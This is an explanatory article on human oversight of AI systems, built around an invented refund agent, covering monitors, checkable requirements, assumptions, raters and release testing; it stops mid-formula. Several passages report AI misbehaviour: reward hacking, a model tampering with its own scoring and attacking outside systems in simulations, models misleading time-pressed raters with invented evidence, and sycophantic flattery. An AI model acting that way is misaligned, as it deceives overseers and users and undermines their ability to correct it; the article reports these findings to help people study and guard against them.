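# Human Oversight of AI Systems in Development and Operation: Checking Requirements and Diagnosing Violations

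## What human oversight of an AI system involves

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of watching the system, and intervening when needed, to reduce the harm its use may cause. An overseer is someone to whom an organisation has given this task, along with the information and authority to do it. A radiologist who checks the findings that an AI tool marks on a scan is an overseer, and so is a technician who tracks the tool's error rate from month to month. European Union law requires such oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

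*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity by which people aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields developed the definition after a seminar in 2025. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. "Sufficiently" reflects that oversight cannot remove every risk and works alongside other safeguards. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. At a minimum, the overseer takes over when the system fails. A more demanding form requires the overseer to detect faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding form requires the person and the system to do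 better together than either would alone, so the overseer must also leave correct outputs untouched.

The subject has two origins, software engineering and research on people who supervise automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants whose designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they failed. An operator who seldom controls the plant loses the skill to do so, yet must judge a computer that the designers installed because it does the job better. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes supervision as a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) also includes diagnosing problems, between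 monitoring and intervening. In software engineering, *Requirements Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Fickas and Feather, 1995) proposes adding code to a running program to gather evidence on whether, and how far, the program meets its requirements. The proposal was intended for software that stays in use for years while its surroundings change.

### A refund agent and the basic terms

The following example is invented. An online shop uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund claims a day. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results; this one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. The shop has set three requirements, a requirement being a statement of what must hold in the world when people use the system:

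- R1: a human approval of the same order precedes every refund above €200.
- R2: the agent decides at most 1% of the claims in a week wrongly.
- R3: the share of valid claims that the agent refuses differs by at most two percentage points between two customer groups.

At this volume, R2 allows 700 wrong decisions a week. R3 allows the agent to refuse 3% of valid claims in one group and 5% in the other, but not 3% and 6%.

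An employee who spent thirty seconds on each claim would need 83 hours to read one day's work. The shop therefore relies on traces and monitors. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in a run. For example, a claim arrives, the agent looks up order 5512, an employee approves that order, and the agent pays €340. A monitor is a program that reads traces or a stream of outputs and reports a verdict on whether a requirement holds. For R1, the verdict on the claim above is "satisfied". While a claim is open and the agent has not paid any money, the verdict is "not yet decided". If the agent pays the €340 without prior approval of order 5512, the verdict is "violated". A violation is a case or period in which a requirement does not hold.

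Verdicts can be wrong in two ways. One is a false alarm, where the monitor raises an alarm although the requirement was met. This happens if an employee approves an order in time but the approval reaches the log a minute late. The other is a miss, a violation that a monitor or an overseer fails to notice. If an employee writes a script that presses the approval button, the trace shows approvals and the verdict is "satisfied", although no person has looked at any order. An assumption is a statement about the system's surroundings that must be true for the system's behaviour to meet the requirement. This miss occurs because the assumption that only people press the button is false.

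After a violation, somebody has to diagnose it, which means finding out which component, decision or assumption caused it. If the approval tool displayed the customer's other order, so that the employee approved 5521 instead of 5512, the fault is in the tool, and retraining the agent would not fix it. An intervention is an action that changes what the system does or undoes what it did, such as blocking a payment, overriding a decision, stopping the agent or retraining it.

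### The loop and its three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention has changed. In their radiology case, an AI tool analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist monitors the tool by checking these marks against the image, the patient's history, earlier scans and the known weaknesses of the tool, which performs worse when a patient has moved or had surgery.

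Suppose the tool marks a bleed where the radiologist sees none. The radiologist assesses the risk by considering what could follow from accepting the mark, such as needless treatment, and how far to trust a judgment made in haste. The radiologist then decides to override the tool and intervenes by changing the report. A missed bleed is harder to handle because there is no mark to dispute, and a radiologist who relies on the tool may be reassured by the absence of one.

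A radiologist can correct a single report but cannot tell from individual patients whether the tool makes more errors in one group than in another. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, each with its own version of the loop.

| Layer | Overseers in the radiology case | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who write the reports | The tool's output and the image for one patient | Override the output, seek a second opinion, alert other doctors |
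| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, require retraining |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit records, reports of harm, negligence claims | Order corrections, restrict use, withdraw certification |

The layers of oversight depend on one another. A radiologist who overrides the same error every week cannot fix the tool and has to report the pattern to people who can. Those people need the reports because a tool that performs well on average may still make an error that matters clinically. Oversight at the refund shop is divided in the same way. An employee can check R1 on a single claim, but violations of R2 and R3 show up only when many claims are examined together.

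Co-authors who know radiology wrote the radiology case as an illustration to try out a documentation template, and others did the same for hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery. The exercise revealed design flaws. In the hiring case, for example, two overseers shared a duty, so each could leave it to the other. The exercise did not measure whether this kind of oversight reduces harm.

### Before release, in use and afterwards

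Monitoring and intervening happen mainly at run time, when a system is in use and its actions have real effects. Run time follows development time, when people specify, train, test and approve the system. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, also distinguishes inspection, the later review of what a system has done.

Development is the only period when people can provoke a failure without harming anyone. Testers can send the refund agent forged approvals, repeat a rare kind of claim a thousand times, or compare two versions of the agent on the same cases. They learn how the agent behaves in the situations they thought of, but they have to assume that the shop's real customers and tools resemble the ones in their tests.

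At run time, overseers can see how the system works in real situations. A hospital may find that some scans never reach the AI tool's server, or that a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data. Run time is also the only period in which an overseer can stop a particular wrong action before it takes effect, though often nobody yet knows that the action is wrong. For example, a shop's AI agent may refuse a customer's claim, and the shop may learn only a week later, from a courier's receipt, that the customer had returned the parcel.

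Inspection can use such late evidence and compare thousands of cases, but it comes after the damage. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish it from run-time oversight by whether a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. The length of the delay does not matter by this test, so a shop that holds the day's refunds and reviews them together in the evening is still doing run-time oversight.

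Inspecting an AI system's past outputs prevents future harm only if somebody acts on the findings. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tutors in a university statistics course who spent three months reviewing anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the assistant's answers by then, and the tutors' feedback was incorporated into the assistant only once during the study. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Eight tutors in one course are not representative of all such work, but their experience illustrates the difficulty.

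With agents, more of the work of oversight may have to happen before or after the system acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's operation into specification, action and inspection, and places effective supervision mainly in the first and last stages. Baum and Laux likewise count setting limits in advance as a form of oversight, provided that people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits; otherwise it is ordinary design.

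### Approving and supervising

R1 places a person inside the refund process, since no large refund should go out without approval. Baum and Laux call such a person a "gate", because the process cannot produce its output without them. A "switch" is a supervisor who can prevent, change or override what the system does, but the system runs by default without them. The gate is usually called a "human in the loop" and the switch a "human on the loop". The two can look nearly alike on a screen. An employee who must click to approve a refund is a gate, so the refund is not paid if they do nothing. If the employee instead has thirty seconds to cancel the refund, they are a switch, and it is paid unless they act.

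Baum and Laux conclude that approval by itself is not oversight. An employee who approves every order unread performs a necessary step but exercises no judgment. A supervisor who watches attentively and changes nothing is still overseeing, because they would have intervened if an output had been faulty. The shop can therefore satisfy R1 on all 10,000 daily claims while the approvals protect nobody. Someone also has to oversee the approvers, for instance by checking how often they refuse.

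Usage of the term "oversight" is not settled. In the seminar report of Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists human approval among the activities that serve the aims of oversight. One person may also be both approver and overseer, like a radiologist who must sign each report and also watches for the tool's mistakes. Baum and Laux accept this combination but regard it as a risk, because a person who has to keep a process moving becomes somewhat less detached from it. They recommend adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and designing the system to show where the approver's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

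### Four conditions for effective oversight

Giving a person a role in overseeing an AI system does not make them effective at it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs four things, which together are also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If an overseer sees a factory robot's arm swing towards a worker and presses a stop button that doesn't work, the overseer lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". An overseer whose objections everyone routinely ignores also lacks causal power.

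Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would avert it. For example, a judge might see a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending before studying the case, anchor on it, and notice mainly the facts that agree with it. The judge would still be free to depart from the score but would be poorly placed to tell when to do so.

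Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The overseer has the controls and knowledge to intervene but is thinking of something else when a vehicle fails. Bainbridge had already attributed this to a limit of human attention that motivation does not overcome.

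An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risk while giving other interests due weight. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm, by deliberately overturning the system's high rankings of applicants of colour. Conflicting duties can have a similar but milder effect, for example when a manager is responsible both for correcting unfair rankings and for inviting only the candidates who look best.

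Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as moral responsibility, so effective oversight requires moral responsibility and fitting intentions. On this view, an overseer who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent a harm is not responsible for it. Organisations sometimes hold such overseers responsible anyway, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

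The four conditions rest on conceptual argument. They come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions describe a single person, whereas organisations tend to divide the work among several people. In the radiology case, the safety officer knows the trend in the tool's errors, while a governance committee has the authority to limit its use. The refund shop could be in the same position if a night clerk sees large refunds going out without approval while the only person allowed to stop the agent is asleep.

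## Writing requirements that can be checked

Requirements usually start as broad aims. The managers of the refund shop, for example, want the agent to "refund customers fairly and correctly". Two people could watch the agent for a week, disagree about whether it had done so, and have no way to settle it. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (Chopra, 2012) gives the example of a client who wants software to order goods "quickly". An engineer who decides that this means two days has made a business decision that the client should have made.

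### From a broad aim to R1, R2 and R3

Engineers can break an aim down with a goal model, which is a tree with the aim at the top, more specific goals below it and, at the bottom, tasks that a person or a program can carry out. Under AND decomposition, a goal succeeds only if everything directly below it succeeds. Under OR decomposition, one success is enough.

*An Automated Approach to Monitoring and Diagnosing Requirements* (Wang, McIlraith and colleagues, 2007) uses such a model for SquirrelMail, an email program of about 70,000 lines of code. Sending an email is an AND decomposition, because the program must load the login form, process the request and send the message. Processing the request is an OR decomposition, because the program either opens the page for writing an email or reports that it cannot find the mail server.

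Wang and colleagues attach a precondition and an effect to each goal and task. The precondition must be true beforehand and the effect must be true afterwards. For a task *a* with precondition *p* and effect *q*, the rule is:

failed(*a*) ⇔ ran(*a*) ∧ (¬*p* before ∨ ¬*q* after)

A task fails if it runs when its precondition is false, or if it runs and its effect does not follow. In a sample log, SquirrelMail runs "send message" although webmail has not started, and no email goes out, so the task fails on both counts. Because the task is under an AND node in the goal tree, the goal of sending an email fails too. People can later use the same tree to diagnose a violation.

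The shop's aim could break down like this:

- Refund customers fairly and correctly (AND)
  - Decide claims correctly, with at most 1% wrong in a week (R2)
    - Find out whether the customer returned the goods (OR): read the courier's receipt, or ask the warehouse
    - Apply the refund policy
    - Pay or refuse
  - Have a person approve large refunds before payment (R1)
  - Refuse valid claims about equally often in both customer groups (R3)

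R1 becomes a precondition of paying, and the effect is that the customer has the money. R2 and R3 concern many claims together, so they stay with the higher-level goals.

A goal model contains only what its makers thought of. None of the three requirements covers speed, so the agent could pay one customer group a month later than the other and still meet them all. Wang and colleagues assume that the goal model, the preconditions and the effects are correct and complete, so their method would not reveal the gap. Someone who knows the shop and its customers has to read the tree and look for what is missing.

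### Specification, assumptions and requirement

Even a precise requirement is not yet an instruction to software. R1 concerns a person who approves an order, whereas the agent can only read an entry in a log. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave set out the difference in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement R describes the world around the software. A specification S describes what the software must do with the signals it can read and control. Assumptions about the world, K, connect the two. The engineers' task is to find an S for which

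K, S ⊢ R

holds, meaning that the requirement follows logically from the assumptions and the specification together. If an assumption is false, the software can do everything in its specification and the requirement can still fail.

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through a case with a car's handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when, and only when, the driver wants to drive off. Software cannot observe what a driver wants, so the controller reads a signal for engine speed. Its specification is to switch the brake off when the signal reads "up". The argument that this meets the requirement rests on a chain of assumptions:

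- The signal reads "up" if and only if the engine is speeding up.
- The engine speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator if and only if they want to drive off.
- The brake releases if and only if the controller switches it off.

On a hot day, the air conditioning starts and also makes the engine speed up. The signal correctly reads "up" and the controller correctly switches the brake off, but the driver does not want to move. Testing the software against its specification would not reveal the fault, which lies in the second assumption. The engineers could make an exception for air conditioning or choose another signal, such as a button the driver presses.

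Van Lamsweerde also recalls a serious incident during an Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The incident might have resulted from an unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. This assumption is false when an aircraft aquaplanes, because it moves without its wheels turning.

The argument for R1 has the same form. The specification is that the agent pays more than €200 only if the approval log already contains an entry with the same order number. R1 follows if only employees can create entries and the approval tool shows the employee the same order that it records. The agent still meets its specification when the script presses the approval button, which breaks the first assumption, and when the tool displays the wrong order, which breaks the second.

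To find such weaknesses in advance, van Lamsweerde recommends asking what could make each critical assumption false. The analyst breaks the answers down until experts can judge how likely and how serious each one is. The shop's assumption would be false if something other than an employee created an entry, such as a script or a forgotten test account. If the experts consider the script likely, the shop can change the approval tool, or monitor the assumption by looking for approvals that arrive faster than a person can read.

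### Satisfied, violated or neither

Even when a requirement is precise, an observer may be unable to tell when it fails. Chopra therefore asks separately whether an observer can establish that a requirement holds in a particular case and whether an observer can establish that somebody has violated it. Below are the answers for several of Chopra's examples, which are slightly reworded.

| Requirement | Can an observer establish satisfaction? | Can an observer establish violation? |
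|---|---|---|
| Order goods within two days of an authorised request | Yes, for each request | Yes, once one request is late |
| Order requested goods eventually | Yes, once the order goes out | No, because the order may still come |
| Order goods within two days in 60% of cases | No, because the period is missing | No, for the same reason |
| Order goods within two days in 60% of cases each month | Yes | Yes |
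| Handle all requests fairly | No | No |
| Handle requests in the order in which they arrive | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the shop required the agent to pay every valid claim "eventually". If a claim is still unpaid after three months, a monitor cannot establish that the requirement has been met or violated, because the agent could still pay tomorrow. Vague wording does not cause this problem, since "eventually" has an exact meaning in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. If the shop adds a limit of 14 days, the verdict on an unpaid claim is "not yet decided" on day 5 and "violated" on day 15.

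The absence of violations also does not show that the agent will always meet a requirement. The agent may have met R1 on every claim so far, but there is no limit to the number of claims it could make in the future.

Chopra considers a requirement that nobody can violate worse than one that nobody can meet. An engineer given an impossible requirement will sooner or later go back to the client, but if the requirement is only that something happen "eventually", the client can never show that it has been violated, even if the engineer builds nothing. Zave and Jackson are less strict, excluding "eventually" from specifications but accepting it in what a client asks for. Chopra's stricter view is more useful for oversight, since an overseer needs to know when to raise an alarm, and a deadline is usually easy to add.

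### Allowing some failures, and limiting when a requirement applies

R2 allows the agent to make some mistakes, but not too many. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, call this an awareness requirement, which is a requirement about how often another requirement succeeds or fails. For example, a system should succeed more than 95% of the time over any one-month period. For R2, the underlying requirement is "the agent decides this claim correctly", the target is 99% and the period is a week.

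Souza and colleagues give further examples of awareness requirements for an ambulance dispatch system. Dispatching an ambulance may fail at most once a week. Ambulances must arrive within 10 minutes in 60% of cases and within 15 minutes in 80%, measured daily. A success rate must not fall two months in a row. One awareness requirement can also refer to another. For example, searches of the call database must succeed 95% of the time each week, and this weekly target must be met 75% of the time over a month. A single bad week then requires a small remedy, while two bad weeks out of four require a deeper look at the database.

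Assumptions can have targets too. Souza and colleagues require that the communication networks work 99% of the time when somebody tries to receive an emergency call. They don't state the period over which to measure this, so by Chopra's test nobody could show that the target had been missed.

Any requirement stated as a percentage is harder to check when some cases have no verdict. Suppose that by Sunday night the shop knows of 600 wrong decisions among the week's 70,000, and 300 other decisions still await evidence from couriers. The final number of errors will be between 600 and 900, and R2 allows 700, so the verdict on the week is "not yet decided". A monitor that leaves out the 300 would wrongly report "satisfied".

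Some requirements should hold only under stated conditions. Chopra criticises a specification language in which a smart fridge may communicate with "as many" food packages "as possible" when the home is short of resources, because nobody can tell when the fridge has done too little. Chopra would instead list the conditions and give each its own firm requirements. The fridge must communicate with every package in normal operation but is exempt from this requirement in abnormal operation. The shop could require the agent to meet R2 while the courier's tracking service works, and to hold all claims that depend on a receipt while the service is down. R1 would apply in both conditions.

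The conditions under which a requirement applies should be monitored too. In *Optimizing Monitoring Requirements in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Ali, Griggio and colleagues describe a museum guide that may use voice recognition only in the reception area and only when it is quiet there. If the reception is always noisy, the condition never holds, so a requirement tied to it never applies and produces no violations. The shop should therefore record, alongside the verdicts on R2, how often the tracking service was working.

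### Published rules for the behaviour of AI models

Many requirements for AI systems include no number or deadline. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. The developers use such documents to guide training, and outsiders can compare a model's answers with them. But readers who apply the same clause to the same answer may disagree about whether the answer complies.

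*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests model specifications with scenarios that force a choice between values. Five OpenAI models answered the scenarios, and three leading models from different developers or model families judged whether the answers complied with OpenAI's specification. The judges agreed only moderately and interpreted principles and particular words differently. Frequent violations by all five models were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where their answers differed widely. Conflicting principles were one cause. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no guidance on which was better.

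The judges in this test were language models, so the result does not show how much human readers would disagree. Newer models may agree more often than those from 2025. Even if all three judges agreed, they could share a reading that the document's writers did not intend.

Conflicting clauses and unclear wording need different fixes. If two clauses require opposite things in the same situation, no answer can satisfy both, so the developer has to decide which takes priority. If readers interpret a clause differently, it needs a definition, an example or an explicit ruling on the difficult case. Without these fixes, somebody else makes the decision, as the engineer in Chopra's example does when choosing what "quickly" means. *Mind the Gap* (2026), drawing on work by Buyl and colleagues, points out that conflicting or incomplete principles leave wide discretion to the annotators who rank a model's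 answers and to the training algorithm.

The shop can test its refund policy in the same way before giving it to the agent. Three employees could each decide the same hundred claims independently. If they disagree about whether a scratched phone counts as "damaged on arrival", the policy needs a better definition of damage.

### Turning a policy into formal rules

A formal rule removes disagreement between readers because a program computes the verdict. Someone first has to translate the policy into a formal rule, and language models can now draft the translation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language for AI agents and reports that leading models can translate ordinary language into it. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8%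 to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

These results are compatible because they cover different languages and tasks. The PDDL figure comes from a single benchmark and may not apply to current models or short business rules. Dantas and colleagues also give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty, but their explanation of the danger does not depend on the exact figure. A translation can be valid in form but wrong in meaning, and a monitor will then report "satisfied" for a rule that nobody intended.

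An example from Kamath and colleagues shows how small the difference between a policy and its formal rule can be. A retailer's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule allows a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order or if its name contains the words "gift card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the rule as printed does not require that the gift card exist or belong to the customer. The retailer would have to rely on the refund tool to reject a gift card that fails either condition. Kamath and colleagues report that their agents conformed to the rules 100% of the time, but such a score cannot reveal a condition missing from the rules.

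People make similar mistakes. *Exploiting Requirements Variability for Software Customization and Adaptation* (Lapouchnian, 2011) states that packaging an order should fail less than 5% of the time, evaluated weekly. But its formula divides the past week's failures by the number of orders ever packaged. At 1,000 orders a week, that number reaches 21,000 after 21 weeks. If every order in week 21 failed, the formula would give 1,000 / 21,000, or 4.8%, and the requirement would appear to hold.

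A person therefore has to check that the formal rule means what the organisation intended. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that this is manageable. In mathematics, a program can check a long proof line by line, while a person checks only that the short formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The essay does not measure how well people do this work. Lapouchnian's formula is short enough to read in a minute.

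Checking a rule by reading it is safer when the checker also tries it on cases with known answers. For the gift card rule, these would include a card that does not exist and a card that belongs to somebody else. For the packaging rule, a week in which everything fails would expose the error. People who know the policy should choose the cases. They should not take cases from the model that translated the policy, because if it misread the policy, it may repeat the mistake in its test cases.

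### Who sets the thresholds, and what stands in for the unobservable

The shop cannot use a formula to determine whether 1% is the right limit for R2. Chopra assigns such decisions to the stakeholders, the people whose needs the system is supposed to meet, because they live with the consequences. Engineers can tell them what each limit would cost and whether it is feasible. The shop's stakeholders include customers as well as managers. A manager who thinks of the limit as 1% may accept it more readily than the customers affected by the 700 wrong decisions would.

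The same people should decide when a threshold changes. In one example from Souza and colleagues, the dispatch system messages all its users when ambulances miss their arrival targets. To avoid repeated messages, the system then lowers the targets from 60% to 50% and from 80% to 70%. This reduces the number of messages, but patients wait as long as before. Chopra objects in principle to systems that revise their own requirements. A practical compromise is to let the software silence repeated messages but keep the original targets until a person changes them.

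Many requirements also need a proxy, something observable that stands in for what cannot be observed directly. Ali and colleagues give the example of a museum guide that should offer information to visitors who are interested in a work of art. The guide cannot observe interest, but it can register that a visitor looks at the work for a long time or keeps coming back to it. Souza and colleagues measure whether emergency calls are unambiguous by counting how often two ambulances go to the same place. Van Lamsweerde describes the general pattern, in which the engineer replaces the unobservable condition with an observable one and assumes that each is true if and only if the other is.

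That assumption can fail in two ways. A visitor with no interest in a painting may stand in front of it while waiting for a friend, and a visitor who loves it may walk past because the room is crowded. The shop should look for both kinds of cases for every proxy.

R2 needs a proxy because the shop does not know at the time which decisions are wrong. The shop could count the complaints that employees find justified. But customers who wrongly received money will not complain, and some who were wrongly refused will give up. To estimate how many errors the count misses, employees can thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose justified complaints amount to 0.4% of claims, while the employees find 15 errors in a sample of 500, or 3%. Even allowing for chance in the sample, the complaints miss most of the errors, and R2 is probably violated even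 though it appears to be met when only complaints are counted.

A proxy that is accurate at first can also become less accurate once people act on it. If the shop moves its complaint form to a page that few customers find, complaints will fall even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The shop would notice only if it kept drawing the random sample after the complaint figures improved.

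## Checking the system during development

Before release, people have several chances to examine a system and refuse to let it go further. The refund shop could divide the work like this:

| Review point | What people inspect | What counts as a failure | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Past claims and their outcomes; the exercises on which the agent practises | Wrong outcomes recorded as right; exercises the agent can pass by cheating | The person responsible for training |
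| Human ratings | Raters' judgments of the agent's answers | Raters approve wrong answers or disagree widely | The person responsible for training |
| Testing | Decisions on a random sample of claims | More errors than the test plan allows | The head of testing |
| Adversarial testing | Decisions on cases designed to make the agent fail | One large refund without a valid approval | The head of testing |
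| Behaviour audit | Conduct over long runs, including when the task is impossible | Cheating, concealment or exceeding its authority | An auditor outside the development team |
| Release decision | All the evidence, and the plan for run time | Missing evidence, or no working way to stop the agent | A named manager |

A shop that buys a finished model has to rely on the developer's account of the training data and ratings. If that account is inadequate, the shop can refuse to buy.

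### Training data and training tasks

The shop's archive of past claims records what employees decided, which was not always right. If employees often refused valid claims for gifts, an agent trained on the archive will tend to do the same. Before anyone trains an agent on the archive, a reviewer can reinvestigate a random sample of the claims and count the wrong outcomes.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reviewers then have to inspect how each task is scored. If the shop scored its agent by the number of claims closed per hour, the agent could score well by refusing every claim. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

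Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two interventions during development. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the settings in which models attempt tasks) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairing them. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

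To study the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of the company's public models. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training does, and Anthropic does not regard them as the only cause of misbehaviour.

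### Human raters and convincing mistakes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The method depends on the raters being right. Yet most major RLHF papers do not report how much their raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

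Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs from models after RLHF, although the models were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test that the raters wrote.

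Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments only for being plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and the newer model accounts for part of the difference.

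The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Its evidence about raters is stronger, because people short of time approved more than 40% of the wrong answers in the reading tasks even before RLHF. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

Later evidence supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show that the problem extends beyond laboratories.

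The shop can check its raters' accuracy by mixing in claims whose correct outcome it already knows. If raters approve many wrong decisions, the shop should stop training on their ratings until they have more time or better evidence.

### When checking is easier than producing

Human checking works best when it takes less effort than doing the task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

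Refund claims also vary in how easily an employee can check them. If a customer says they returned a parcel on Tuesday, an employee can check the courier's receipt in seconds. But to judge whether a scratch in a photograph existed before delivery, the employee has to weigh the same evidence as the agent. A persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent may even make the employee's judgment worse.

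Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking easier. The shop could spend an hour on each of several hundred old claims, record the correct decisions, and test every new version of the agent against them within minutes. As with the test cases for a formal rule, the record has to come from someone other than the agent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that tests an AI writes for its own program are not independent evidence, so the user has to check them as well.

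When an agent checks its own work, an error it reports deserves attention, but a report of no errors is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But they missed nearly four in ten wrong results and repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

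### How far AI-written critiques help

A second AI model can help a human checker by finding evidence or pointing out possible mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model was factually accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with high-quality human labels.

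| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding where its confidence was low | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI checker had low confidence on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. People could therefore improve the result even though the AI was better overall.

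When the AI showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, raters relied on it too much. Showing them search results and quotations instead helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as the raters gained practice, this evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An organisation that introduces AI assistance should therefore keep measuring its checkers' accuracy after the first trial.

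Critiques can also draw a person's attention away from other problems. Based on a feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique of a research paper can cover a wide range of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors notice. The shop could avoid this by asking employees to record their own decision before seeing the critique.

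Relying only on AI checkers is riskier when the task is hard to check. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), two small models rarely accepted false answers to a set of graduate-level science questions. On a harder set, one of them accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, although a different pair of models could still tell true answers from false ones.

Strong AI judges also differ in the mistakes they make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models and found that their mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some judges gave full credit for partial evidence, and others added conditions that nobody had set. The shop could use two judges and send the cases they disagree on to a person, but it would still miss the mistakes both judges make.

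### A release test for R2

Suppose the shop tests the agent against R2's 1% limit by giving it *n* randomly chosen claims, and will release it only if every decision is correct. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it passes is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

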